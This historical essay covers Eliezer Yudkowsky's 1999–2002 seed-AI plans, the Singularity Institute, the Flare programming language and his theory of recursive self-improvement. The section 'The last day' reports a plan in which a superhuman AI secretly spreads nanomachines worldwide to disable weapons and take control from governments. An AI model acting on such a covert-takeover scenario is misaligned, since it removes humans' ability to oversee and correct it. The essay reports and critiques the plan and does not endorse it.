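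Aicore One, also called Chrystalyn, would be a minimal version of Elisson. Programmers would write its codelets by hand, in terms that made sense to people. It would be at least as good as EURISKO at examining and improving itself, but could not learn a new subject on its own or adapt to changes in its architecture. He expected it to spot bugs, translate between data formats and learn the habits of a program's users. Its main purpose was to give companies something to build on, and so start the industry.

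Flare One would complete the language. A program could then inspect its own running state and spread its work over several processors. Yudkowsky thought parallel programs in Flare would have no practical advantage, however, until the self-optimizing compiler was built several stages later. If Aicore One was ready, it would help programmers edit and debug their code.

Flare Two, at least a year later, would put Aicore into the language itself. Most software has an interface, a list of commands that other programs can give it. Programmers would turn each interface into a domdule by labelling the commands, describing their consequences and teaching the AI what they were for. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI could then use the software by itself, given only a goal. But an AI cannot judge from a label such as "deletes a file" when deleting a file would be wise. It also has to understand the situation,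 and he was counting on Aicore to have learned to do that by then.

Aicore Two would be a new version written entirely in Flare, with the most popular domdules built in. It would come with the Planetary AI Pool, a central store where AIs worldwide exchanged what they had learned. One word processor might discover that people who make regular entries in a document like to have the date added, and another could download the rule and try it. Yudkowsky's other example was the rule EURISKO had used on its fleets, to investigate cases close to extremes. He worried that the pool would collect all the easy improvements in its first two days and nothing interesting would happen afterwards. The fear was reasonable, since EURISKO had run out of improvements in the same way. He noted that the pool would apply far more computing power to small adjustments without being any more intelligent than the best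 single machine in it.

The self-optimizing compiler was the stage he found exciting. After a few years of work by volunteers and companies, some domdules would understand Flare programs and others would understand other languages. Together they could translate any program into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. The AI could then read all of its own code and start to optimize itself.

Yudkowsky credited this idea to Dan Clemmensen, another member of the Extropian circle. In an April 1996 essay, reposted in *Paths to the Singularity* (Broderick, 2002), Clemmensen predicts an intelligence that rewrites its own software, and calls better programming tools the most cost-effective way to bring it about. The essay does not mention a compiler, so Yudkowsky was presumably crediting something later. Clemmensen also expected people to remain part of the system, supplying goals, decisions and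 pattern recognition, because AI research still had major gaps, whereas Yudkowsky's compiler would have to recognise patterns itself.

Yudkowsky's compiler would treat a program as a prototype and write new code that did "the same thing". Unlike an ordinary compiler, which translates a program without knowing its purpose, it would have to understand what the program was for. He made this a condition ("if the AI has a reasonable understanding of the logic behind the program") and expected that meeting it would take several years of experiments. Even then, he thought, such a compiler would be far from a seed AI.

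Aicore Three was to cover some of that distance by having the AI learn the connections between domdules, which people had to make until then. All the existing domdules would come together, and the system's total intelligence would take "a huge leap". The AI would also get an explanation of its own code that it could understand, so that it could improve the design. In this plan, the effort of combining domdules, which could make the whole scheme fail, disappears because "the links will be learned". Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might study similarities between domdules, but this is a very brief answer to such a large problem.

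He was more cautious about what Aicore Three could do. He expected a superbly optimised program that knew all kinds of coding tricks but couldn't do scientific research. Research required "a fundamental spark of creativity", and he was not sure the program would have it.

If the industry flourished, Flare and Aicore might eventually merge, and people would program computers by telling them what they wanted in plain English. Yudkowsky thought this could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, and recommended doing nothing to encourage it. This recommendation is odd because his plan depended on getting AI into as much of the world's software as possible.

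The last project was Elisson. The team would take the best version of Aicore, remove the remaining shortcuts, and explain everything to it, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the design. Elisson's goal would be to think better, measured by how well it could represent, predict and manipulate reality. Aicore Three might lack an ingredient that Elisson needed, and for this the plan said only "We will add the spark of creativity", without explaining how.

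He did argue that inventing new designs was only a short step from understanding the existing one. If a search through all possible designs would find an innovation in theory, a mind that understood how searches work should be able to find it in practice. But there are too many possible designs for the step to be short. A program of only 300 bits, shorter than a line of text, has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The mind would need to know where to look, which is most of what people mean by creativity.

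### The last day

Once Elisson showed flashes of real intelligence, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. He argued that Cro-Magnons, meaning modern humans, are better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability should jump sharply at the human level. But Neanderthals never had the chance to program, and the comparison gives no measure of how large the jump would be. If he was wrong and the AI stopped at the human level, the institute would have to "go public" and hope for the best.

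The superhuman AI would then use a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop nanotechnology, probably within days. Its microscopic machines would spread around the world in secret until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. When a reader, John Grigg, remarked that taking control might upset those in power, Yudkowsky replied "I know" and said he was working on a section about it.

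An earlier version of the ending used the whole planet's computers. In October 1999, in *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined a tradition of donating the world's spare computing power to the institute for one day each January. The seed AI would start running on 8 January 2008. It would begin to rewrite itself wholesale at nine in the morning, Eastern time, and the Singularity would be over by two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic." He dropped the idea before publishing the plan, partly because a program running on everyone's computers would be a tempting target for protesters and regulators.

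### The timetable and its revision

Yudkowsky called all his development times "wild guesses" and gave them only for the first two products. He hoped to release Flare Zero within a year, and to have Aicore One doing something impressive two or three years after handing Flare over to another developer. He did not expect Aicore to have many users for at least four years, so he called his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". This left six years for everything from Flare One to Elisson, including a compiler that could not be built until other people had done several years of work. He thought it was pointless to schedule those stages so far ahead, but without a schedule he could not tell whether the plan would meet the deadline it was created to meet.

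In a note added after the institute was founded in July 2000, he declared much of the plan obsolete. A private team would now build the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an AI industry. He attributed the change mainly to the better understanding of seed AI in version 2 of the design, and kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now thought.

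By January 2001 Yudkowsky expected the Singularity around 2008, with a range extending to 2020. A reader remembered earlier dates of 2035 and 2025 and asked what had changed. Yudkowsky replied that he used to imagine the whole human race pooling its computers to run the AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs a vast number of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip could do in sequence. The argument works only if most of that parallel activity is wasted, because doing the same operations one after another does not reduce their number.

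Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked where the development plans, staff and funding were. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, but added, "I didn't say I had written it down". He said the institute first needed tax-exempt status. He also had to make the design detailed enough for engineers to work from, and then the institute had to raise the money and hire them. He said he was nevertheless a lot closer to the "first line of code" than he had been a couple of years before.

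## The Singularity Institute and the Flare programming language, 2000–2003

The Singularity Institute was about six months old when Yudkowsky gave this answer, and it was not yet accepting donations. He, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) had incorporated it in Georgia on 27 July 2000, according to the institute's own account, which Timelines quotes. A Wikipedia article of November 2005, which survives as a blog post titled *Yudkowsky* (2005), puts the founding five days earlier, but the institute's date is probably more reliable.

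The Atkinses provided the institute's first money, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of a later Wikipedia article. The dates are consistent with this, since the institute did not announce until 8 April 2001 that it had tax-exempt status and could take donations, and so had few other ways to pay its bills in its first eight months. Afterwards it described itself as funded solely by individual donors.

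The institute stayed very small. Its funding doubled every year up to 2002, according to the 2005 Wikipedia article, which gives no amounts. The same article says that the institute hired its second full-time employee, executive director Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. It therefore had only one full-time employee throughout the Flare project, presumably Yudkowsky, who signed his emails as the institute's research fellow. A three-month fundraising drive in 2004 raised $35,000, which the institute considered a success.

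On its tax form for 2000, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it kept this wording until 2006. By "Friendly AI" it meant an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so as it changes itself. The word "Friendly" on the form is weak evidence of what the founders had in mind in July 2000, because the institute would normally have filed the form after the year ended, and by April 2001 Yudkowsky had released a draft of a long work on Friendly AI.

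### A private team

In a note that Timelines dates to 1 September 2000, about five weeks after the Singularity Institute was founded, Yudkowsky dropped his plan for an open-source industry in favor of a private team. That January he had argued that no single team could build a seed AI. The private team was to build the seed AI in three stages, which the note does not name.

The institute cut its estimate of the work because of version 2 of Yudkowsky's design, a document two months older than the institute itself. Nobody had built or tested any part of the design in the meantime, so Yudkowsky was right to write only that it "may make it possible" to manage with fewer resources.

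The new strategy needed a paid team, which the institute could not afford. In the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky announced the institute's tax exemption in a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He said the institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its "long-term purpose" was to design, develop and teach the seed AI.

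### A leader for Flare

The institute's first software project was Flare, a programming language that volunteers could start on right away. The old plan had treated it as the first and easiest step, but progress had been slow. On 11 June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the SL4 list in *Flare vs LISP* that he still had not written up the language.

Five weeks later he had some informal documents for programmers and was looking for someone to take over. In *PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky (2001) invited anyone who wanted to be "the Larry Wall of Flare" to contact him (Wall created the programming language Perl). He had no funding for the project. A programmer in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky lived, had offered to lead it part-time as a volunteer and wanted to use C++ to write the first interpreter, the program that would run Flare code. Yudkowsky warned that an official launch might not come for a while.

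A week later, on 24 July, Yudkowsky (2001) forwarded a message from Dmitriy Myshkin in *Fwd: flare announcement*. The institute's board had chosen Myshkin, presumably the programmer from Atlanta, as leader. He was "elated and honored" to accept, and hoped that Flare would speed up the institute's work on seed AI.

The Flare Project's website listed a team of five. Myshkin was project manager, Mike Li was senior architect, Michael Baj and Richard Walker were software engineers, and Yudkowsky was responsible for "Specifications, Architecture". Formally, Myshkin answered only to the board. But the design remained largely Yudkowsky's, and two of the main documents carry the line "Not written by Dmitriy Myshkin."

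Unlike the AI, the language was to be open-source, under a licence copied almost word for word from Python's. The institute thus kept the part of the old strategy in which outsiders would help make the tools.

### What annotation adds

Flare's main idea was that a programmer should be able to add information to anything in a program without disturbing what is already there. The Singularity Institute (2001) called this "annotative" programming and presented it as a possible successor to object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that combine data with the procedures for using it. The institute admitted that this was "a big claim".

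Flare was to rest on XML, in which a pair of labels, or tags, surrounds each item, and items can contain other items. The institute's example was a person called Bob, whose description PLDB's *Flare*, an entry in a database of programming languages, preserves. Suppose that one programmer has written a module about people, which records Bob's name and number of hands. Another programmer has written a module about society and wants to record Bob's social status as well. In simplified form, the result would look like this:

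```
<person>
  <name>Bob</name>
  <hands>2</hands>
  <p-society>
    <status>19</status>
  </p-society>
</person>
```

The second programmer would type only `person%.status = 19`. Flare would then put the status in a separate compartment, called a plane, tagged `p-society`. The module about people would not see the status unless it accessed that plane, so it could not treat the number as one of Bob's own features or overwrite it. A third module could still read the status by naming the plane.

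Adding a property to an object is easy in Python too, but the overview lists several problems with it. Code that examines everything stored on Bob will treat the status as part of him. If two modules both use the name "status", one will overwrite the other's value. Python treats the name as only a string, so there is nowhere to record what kind of thing a status is. Since 19 is a plain number, a programmer has to turn it into an object before attaching a further note to it, such as who supplied it.

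In Flare, a programmer could annotate a number, a note on that number, or a whole category. The Flare Project's *Idioms of Flare* gives an example in which a program marks "arms" as upper limbs. The program adds this note once, through one person's arms, and can then read it from anyone else's arms.

The program itself would have the same structure. Programmers would write in FlareSpeak, a notation resembling Python, and their editor would convert it into XML called FlareCode. Each variable and procedure would become a labelled item that could hold notes. Ideally, the program's running state (its current values and unfinished steps) would also be XML, but in *Goals of Flare* (2001) the institute thought it could probably manage without this.

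### Why a seed AI might need it

A seed AI has to read its own code, change it, and find out whether the change helped. EURISKO had mostly introduced errors when it edited its own code. The institute expected a young AI to have the same trouble, because it would not yet be intelligent enough to work out what its code was for from the instructions alone. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky as wanting a language that would let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code".

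*Goals of Flare* outlines how one attempt at an improvement might go. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. A programmer attaches a rule, or "invariant", to a procedure, for instance that it must not affect anything outside itself.
2. The AI reads the notes on the code to find out what the procedure does.
3. It edits the FlareCode directly.
4. It runs the new version. If this breaks the rule, Flare reports an error and the AI can discard the edit.
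5. Otherwise the AI measures the new version's performance on a set of tests, which are stored as another note on the procedure.

The AI could add its own notes and so build up knowledge of how its parts worked. One part could also monitor another as it ran step by step and record each intermediate value, which usually requires a debugger.

Rules and tests of this kind might have caught many of EURISKO's bad edits, but Flare offered no help with the third step, in which the AI has to think of a change worth trying. The Singularity Institute acknowledged this, and estimated that nine-tenths or perhaps 97% of self-improving AI is "cognitive science" rather than a matter of programming languages. It expected the language to matter most at the beginning, when a good one would spare the researchers from having to become specialists in compilers and interpreters.

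Much of the design had little to do with self-modification. A loop in Flare would handle all its items in parallel unless the programmer asked for one at a time. Flare would also keep track of every reference to an object, so that deleting something another part of the program still needed would cause an error. The designers accepted that a program might take, say, three times as long as it should, because faster hardware would eventually make up for it. They tried to avoid running times that grew with the square of the amount of data, which buying more machines could not offset for long. They drew this distinction because the institute hoped one day to run its AI on large numbers of processors.

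The Flare Project catalogued its planned features by level. An early interpreter might reach Level Three and a production version Level Seven. A Level Nine adaptation of the language would be something like "a small embedded AI". The plan was very ambitious for five people, at least one of whom worked part-time.

### The case for Lisp

Much of this was already familiar to Lisp programmers. Lisp stores both programs and data as lists, so one Lisp program can take another apart and build a new one from the pieces. The institute itself called Lisp the "traditional king" of self-modifying languages, which raises the question of why it did not use Lisp.

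Samantha Atkins, who had asked Yudkowsky about his plans in January, pressed him on this in July. She could hardly think of "a more crippled way" to write something as sophisticated as a superintelligence than to base it on XML, a format for exchanging data. She pointed out that Lisp programs can contain macros, which generate new code, and said she could annotate code "much more richly" in Lisp than in XML. She also objected that XML forces everything into a hierarchy, when many useful relationships are not hierarchical. Translating between FlareSpeak and XML, she added, would waste computing time.

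Yudkowsky replied the next day that lists break when a program adds to them. His example was the Lisp expression `(plus 2 2)`. The first item is the operation and the rest are the numbers it applies to, so each item's meaning depends on its position. If a program inserts a note into this list, Lisp will try to add the note to the sum. In XML the note would have its own tag, and the interpreter could ignore it. He granted that Lisp programmers could arrange for annotation in special cases, but said that in Flare it would work everywhere. On the other points, he replied briefly that items in Flare could refer to one another and so form any network, and that FlareSpeak would exist only while a person was looking at the code.

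Yudkowsky also wrote that he had never before heard anyone call Lisp superior to Flare, although he had compared the two on the SL4 list five weeks earlier. In that exchange, he had said that Lisp could not give "sentence" one set of properties in an object about prisons and another in an object about speeches, because it had no way to keep the two names apart. This claim was too strong, since Common Lisp, the main modern dialect, has "packages" that separate identical names. *Goals of Flare*, presumably written by Yudkowsky, mentions its writer's substantial experience in C++ "but none whatsoever in LISP".

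Another subscriber, who posted as Reason, sided with Yudkowsky, partly on practical grounds. XML was fashionable, many people were already building tools for it, and an open-source project needed volunteers.

Professional programmers were less kind about Flare. In *Representing code as XML*, posted to a Lisp newsgroup in August, Levi Conley (2001), a newcomer to Lisp, asked whether Flare might make some AI tasks much easier. Wade Humeniuk answered that it would make them "Much Harder". One contributor demanded to know what "annotative" meant, and another suggested that anywhere else an annotation would be called a comment. Erik Naggum advised learning Common Lisp well first. He thought people kept inventing languages for one or two features because they did not know that Lisp would let them add those features themselves.

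Kaz Kylheku had a more technical objection. In C, the heading of a "for" loop has three parts. If a program edits the stored tree and gives a loop a fourth part, the editor cannot display the loop as C, because C has no way to write it. Lisp avoids this problem because any tree, even a nonsensical one, can be printed as a list that a programmer can read. Kylheku mistakenly thought that FlareSpeak could only be turned into XML and not back again, though the designers required both. He also expected Flare to fall back on showing raw XML, and the Flare Project's catalogue does allow the editor to display any code it cannot interpret "as direct FlareCode XML if necessary". This is a serious weakness for a seed AI, because the most unusual code would probably be the code that the AI had written for itself, which is also the code its programmers would most need to read.

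Yudkowsky was right that bare lists are fragile, but Lisp programmers can use other structures too. Lenat had written EURISKO's frames, with their named slots, in Lisp. Flare offered a single convention for every item in every program, which is most useful when strangers combine their work. The institute's ideal was an application made by dropping twenty modules, written by twenty programmers who had never heard of each other, into one folder. This suited the worldwide industry of the earlier plan, but a private team writing its own AI could simply have agreed on some conventions.

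### How far it got

The team hoped to write its first line of code in late August 2001. The Singularity Institute (2001) was already saying on the project's home page that work on the AI itself would probably begin before Flare was ready. In that case, it expected to write the prototype in Python, in a style that imitated Flare, and to switch to Flare as soon as it could.

SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001), the project's page on an open-source hosting site, gives a description and a registration date of 20 July 2001, but no release. It does not show how much code the team wrote, and it remains unclear whether there was ever a partial interpreter. Progress was certainly slow. Five months after the launch, Flare was still a proposal, which its designers explained with code fragments of a few lines each. The project obtained the web address flare.org on 21 December 2001, and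 a version of its website that thanks the donor of the address still refers to the "current proposed design".

Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, citing a September 2007 page on the SL4 list's wiki. Work probably stopped earlier. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the institute "quietly shelved" Flare less than a year after the launch, which would mean by July 2002. Both dates can be right if the institute did not formally cancel Flare until 2003.

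No explanation from the time seems to survive, and the later ones differ. The 2005 article says that the institute's analysts had come to see the invention of a new language as a sign of "ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) says that the institute turned its attention to Friendly AI. Neither article gives a source. The first explanation is more specific and fits the institute's 2001 estimate that the language was at most a tenth of the problem. The second is harder to reconcile with the dates, because Yudkowsky had published his main work on Friendly AI in June 2001, five weeks before the institute launched Flare. A shift of attention could still have ended the project later.

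Neither article mentions the most ordinary explanation, that an unfunded project led by a part-time volunteer ran out of time or enthusiasm. No direct evidence supports this either, but Flare was short of money and people from the start. By 2005 the institute was tentatively planning to write its AI in C++ or Java, two of the languages Flare was meant to improve on.

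## The theory of self-improvement, 2001–2002

While volunteers worked on the Flare language, Yudkowsky was writing the theory of the AI it was meant for. His first account, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, was on the institute's website by August 2001. A long paper followed in 2002.

On 5 August 2001, less than two weeks after the announcement of Flare's leader, Yudkowsky (2001) told the SL4 list in *Milestones for GISAI* that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare". The parts of the AI would first have to work in isolation, then work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would decide in advance exactly how this thought was to happen and build the machinery to carry it out. Symbols, thoughts and deliberation were later milestones. This was a much more modest starting point than in the 1999 plan, where the first version of the AI was supposed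 to be at least as good as EURISKO at improving itself.

By February 2002, Yudkowsky saw self-improvement as a small part of building a seed AI. He guessed that the effort would be 80% general intelligence, 10% self-improvement and 10% Friendliness.

His long paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), has roughly the same balance. It reaches seed AI only in the last of its three parts, after a detailed account of how a general intelligence might work. He sent the abstract to the Extropians list in April 2002. He had written the paper for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. The book did not come out until 2007, so the published version (Yudkowsky, 2007) is dated five years after he wrote it.

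### Physics envy

Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that explains intelligence. Physicists had found simple laws underneath complicated phenomena, and AI researchers hoped to do the same. They picked one feature of the mind, such as deduction or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it. He answered that the bottom layer of an AI is already known to be ones and zeros. Knowing this helps about as much as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms, which does not tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them.

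Yudkowsky thought physics envy also kept researchers from building on one another's work. Other programs could have used EURISKO's heuristics as a tool, for example to tune their settings. But researchers treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis about intelligence, and almost nobody reused its ideas. Even Lenat apparently didn't reuse them in Cyc. Yudkowsky guessed that this was partly because the source code was closed and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

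In his own view, a mind needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, as a body does. He argued this from evolution. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A complicated organ can therefore last only if nearly every member of the species has all the genes for it. He concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to the huge amount of machinery that all people share than to the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

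The argument is a good reason to think that the human mind has a lot of shared machinery, but it does not show that an artificial mind needs as much. Yudkowsky wrote later in the paper that evolution "never refactors its code", meaning that it adds parts without tidying up the design, and a mind built that way may be far more complicated than necessary. He accepted that an AI would be less messy, but expected it to be of roughly the same order of complexity. He warned designers against removing parts that seem specific to humans. The brain area that recognises faces, for instance, may also let people become expert at telling other similar things apart. The later success of large neural networks, which developers train with a fairly simple procedure, counts against his view.

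### Five levels

Yudkowsky called his design "deliberative general intelligence". It has five levels, each built on the one below. Combining two of his examples, about finding the keys to a lock and about billiard balls, shows how the levels fit together. In the combined example, an AI in a simulated world of billiard balls has to find out which balls open a lock.

1. **Code.** Programmers write the data structures that hold each ball's position, speed, size and colour, and the functions that process them.
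2. **Sensory modalities.** A modality is a sense, like sight. The AI's sense for billiards picks out features such as colour, size and grouping, and keeps track of a ball as the same ball when it moves. It also works in reverse, so that the AI can imagine a ball that isn't there.
3. **Concepts.** The AI tries many balls and notices that those that open the lock have similar colours. It stores the central colour, and the spread around it, as the concept "red". It can use this concept to recognise a red ball or to imagine one. It forms the concept "gigantic" from a cluster of sizes in the same way.
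4. **Thoughts.** The AI puts concepts together, as in "red balls are gigantic". From then on, when it imagines a red ball, it imagines a huge one. If it sees a small red ball, the surprise gets its attention.
5. **Deliberation.** One thought leads to another. The AI asks why this ball is small, checks the balls it remembers, and weakens its belief to "most red balls are gigantic". It then tries the small ball in the lock anyway, because only the colour matters.

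Yudkowsky's billiards example ends with the surprise. The fifth step applies his general description of deliberation, in which the AI looks for the mistake when a belief turns out to be wrong.

In this scheme, programmers build the senses, the AI learns its concepts from experience, and it invents thoughts as it needs them. Each domdule had combined noticing, understanding and inventing for a single subject, but here the levels above the senses are shared across all subjects.

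Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level directly and leave out the levels beneath it. In a semantic network, a common way of storing knowledge at the time, "hamburger" is a label linked to other labels. If someone replaced all the labels with random codes, nobody could work out which had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". He compared AI researchers who made this mistake to people who do not know how computers add and try to store every sum as a separate fact. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, they would need eighteen billion billion entries, whereas a small circuit that works on individual digits can do any of the sums. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and did not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason.

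He suggested three senses for a young AI, in order of difficulty: one for billiard balls, one for a large Go board, and one for computer code. The last is the codic cortex of 2000, but he now described more exactly what it should do. A program can compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, either by calling itself repeatedly or by running a loop. The two versions look quite different as text, but he wanted the AI to see them as the same program, just as a person recognizes a chess pawn when it is tilted. He also thought that a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be a mistake, because human sight works only on the kinds of scene that occur in the real world.

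### Concepts that the AI can take apart

Editing EURISKO's heuristics became useful only after Lenat had split them into small pieces. Yudkowsky wanted an AI's concepts to be split up in the same way, and used the concept "five" to explain why.

Yudkowsky preferred an AI that learned to recognise five by matching, rather than one using a counter supplied by a programmer. The AI could not take such a counter apart or adapt it, and a counter written for billiard balls would not count groups of balls, sounds or the AI's own thoughts. To match, the AI would remember a group of five things and pair them off, one by one, with the things in front of it. If nothing was left over on either side, there were five.

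The AI can then form new concepts by changing one condition. If it allows leftovers in the group in front of it, it gets "five or more", and if it allows them in the remembered group, it gets "five or fewer". (The paper has these two the wrong way round.) If it compares two groups in front of it, rather than one with the remembered group, it gets "the same number".

Programmers would teach the AI such concepts through a series of puzzles. Each puzzle is a row of gates, and the AI has to choose the right option at each one. It passes when it gets ten gates in a row right on the first attempt. With two options per gate, it would do this by luck only once in 1,024 tries. Puzzles about pegs and holes would come first, to teach it that one peg cannot fill two holes.

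Yudkowsky saw that the AI might pass the test for the wrong reason. If it spends about the same time looking at each ball, it could learn to pick "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" and never form the concept of five. Psychologists had made a similar mistake with an experiment that seemed to show that infants notice the number of objects in a small group. The infants were actually noticing the total length of the objects' outlines.

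Yudkowsky called the puzzles a major but necessary expense. The paper does not estimate how many an AI would need before it could understand anything as complicated as its own code. His programmers would have had to design lessons, whereas Lenat had to type in the basic concepts of every new subject.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

In the part on seed AI, Yudkowsky splits any process of improvement into an improver and the stock of things it improves. In his main example, human culture, the improver is the human brain, which he thought had stayed about the same for fifty thousand years. The stock is knowledge, which has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier. He calls this weak self-improvement, since the growing stock never changes the improver. Evolution fits the same description. Human ancestors became more intelligent at an increasing rate, but natural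 selection did not become any better at producing them.

In strong self-improvement, a system's changes also make it better at improving. An AI could do this by changing the same programs it uses to make improvements. For example, if it found a better way to notice similarities, it could use that method to look for its next improvement. Yudkowsky knew of no process in nature that works like this.

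Yudkowsky's distinction is less sharp than it looks. People who can write, use mathematics and program computers are better at making discoveries than people who cannot, so culture has improved the improver to some extent. Hanson had made a similar point in 1998, that people had long been improving themselves without an explosion. The distinction holds if the improver means only the brain, which culture has not redesigned. But then the size of the difference depends on how much the brain's fixed design has held people back, which nobody knew.

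He concluded that because strong self-improvement would be new, the history of culture could not show that an AI's progress would be at least exponential early on or at most exponential later. He expected the programmers to do nearly all the work early on, because an AI that isn't intelligent enough to understand its own design cannot improve it much. He warned that recursive self-improvement would follow from having a seed AI, and was "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

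This is a change of emphasis from Yudkowsky's November 1999 definition, in which the AI redesigns itself again and again. The later paper still allows for that, but it makes general intelligence a prerequisite, which AI researchers had been trying and failing to achieve since the 1950s.

### The stages of development

To describe how an AI might get from one condition to the other, Yudkowsky set out several scales, whose stages he called "epochs". Three of them have four stages each:

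| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Shares of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code without changing the method it uses, as a compiler does | Applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more to do | The AI contributes no more than an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | Grasps simple purposes, and so sees what two different ways of storing a list have in common | Finds more with more computing power, but at exponentially rising cost | The AI improves a handful of parts, without noticeably speeding up the project |
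| 3 | Can invent and test new methods for its own parts, though not necessarily better ones | Always sees many possible improvements, but only the programmers open up new kinds | The AI takes over much of the work, but nearly all progress depends on the programmers' creativity |
| 4 | Understands how the parts produce intelligence, and can add a new process that contributes to it | Sometimes opens up new kinds of improvement by itself | The AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

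An AI can be at different stages on the three scales. EURISKO, for example, could invent and test heuristics, roughly stage 3 in the first column, but it eventually ran out of things to try, as in stage 1 or 2 of the second. Another scale, for overall intelligence, runs from a tool to a mind recognisably like a human one but inferior.

In the 1999 plan, a self-optimizing compiler was the most exciting step on the way to the Singularity, though it was supposed to understand the programs it rewrote. In 2002, an optimizing compiler was at the bottom of every column, and Yudkowsky warned that an "AI" without real intelligence would stay at that level permanently.

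The scales help separate abilities that people often confuse, such as inventing a method and inventing a better one. They are less useful for measuring progress because they mostly lack tests, so two observers could easily disagree about whether an AI had "noticeably" sped up its programmers.

All three scales also stop before the AI overtakes its programmers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had left out the obvious next stages, in which the AI does as much as they do, then more, and finally continues without them. The subject was "generally considered taboo" in AI research.

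### One improvement leads to another

Yudkowsky compared strong self-improvement to a row of dominoes, in which the size of the first hardly matters as long as each one knocks over the next.

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not part of either work, makes the comparison more exact. Suppose that the programmers make one improvement, and that every improvement leads the AI to make *r* further ones on average, all equally valuable. The first leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

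1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

| *r* | Total improvements for each one by the programmers | The AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 or more | No limit | Approaches 100% |

Self-improvement therefore makes little difference for a long time. An AI that does half the work only doubles what the programmers achieve. The scale for shares of the work ends at about this point, so on this model an AI could pass through all the scale's stages without anything dramatic happening. The total then rises steeply, from 10 times what the programmers contribute when the AI's share is 0.9 to 100 times when it is 0.99. At a share of 1, the process no longer needs the programmers.

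In reality, *r* would change. It might rise as the AI became more intelligent, or fall as the easy improvements ran out. Suppose *r* is 1.5 for the first improvement, 1 in the next round, then 0.5, then zero. The rounds bring 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75 improvements, for a total of 4.75, and the process stops. An AI can therefore start with *r* above 1 and still stall. To keep going, it has to find new kinds of improvement as fast as it uses up the old ones, the ability Yudkowsky put at stage 4.

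He argued that an AI would not stop at the human level. He wrote that humans were just the first species intelligent enough to study evolution, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the limit for all possible minds lay exactly there. An AI could also add hardware. The human prefrontal cortex had grown about sixfold, relative to other primates, in five million years. Computing power was doubling every eighteen months, and at that rate would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. In 1998 he had accepted that an AI might be stuck at the human level for up to ten years. He now called human-equivalent AI a "chimera" and saw no reason to expect an AI to stay near that level for long.

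This is a strong argument against a limit at exactly the human level, but we can infer much less from it about speed. Progress could slow down at a higher or lower level for reasons unrelated to people. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had "no idea" at what level of intelligence open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast it would go afterwards. He allowed that it might not need general intelligence, since evolution had produced human beings without any. This possibility disturbed him because he could not think of a way to give such a system human moral standards.

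### What was missing

*Levels of Organization* contains no design that anyone could have programmed. Yudkowsky says in the conclusion that the paper gives "a descriptive rather than a constructive account" of intelligence.

The gap is clearest for concepts. A programmer would need a way to store a concept so that the AI could learn it from experience, recognise examples of it, and use it to change what it imagines. He thought each of these three problems would be a serious challenge, and that solving them together would multiply the difficulties. His example was a "triangular light bulb", which most people can picture at once, perhaps as a glass pyramid with rounded edges, although a triangle is flat and a bulb is not. The only method he spelled out, storing a cluster of values for a single feature, works for "red" but not for concepts that depend on a relation between two features. He called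 it "definitely not a complete conceptual system".

Neither the paper nor *General Intelligence and Seed AI* reports an experiment. The paper's evidence comes from other people's research on brains, perception and language. This research supports the idea that people think with the help of mental images, for example, but cannot show that a program with these five levels would be intelligent. Some parts of the theory were small enough to test. A programmer could have built the billiards world, given a program the clustering method, and checked whether it learned "red".

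The papers also give no estimate of anything like *r*, so the theory can fit almost any outcome. It could explain a takeoff by the dominoes being close together, and a stall by the AI lacking the intelligence to begin.

Yudkowsky saw two ways to continue. He could test the theory against what psychologists and neuroscientists knew, or "try to build a mind". He planned to build one as soon as the institute had the money.

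### A threshold for unlimited improvement

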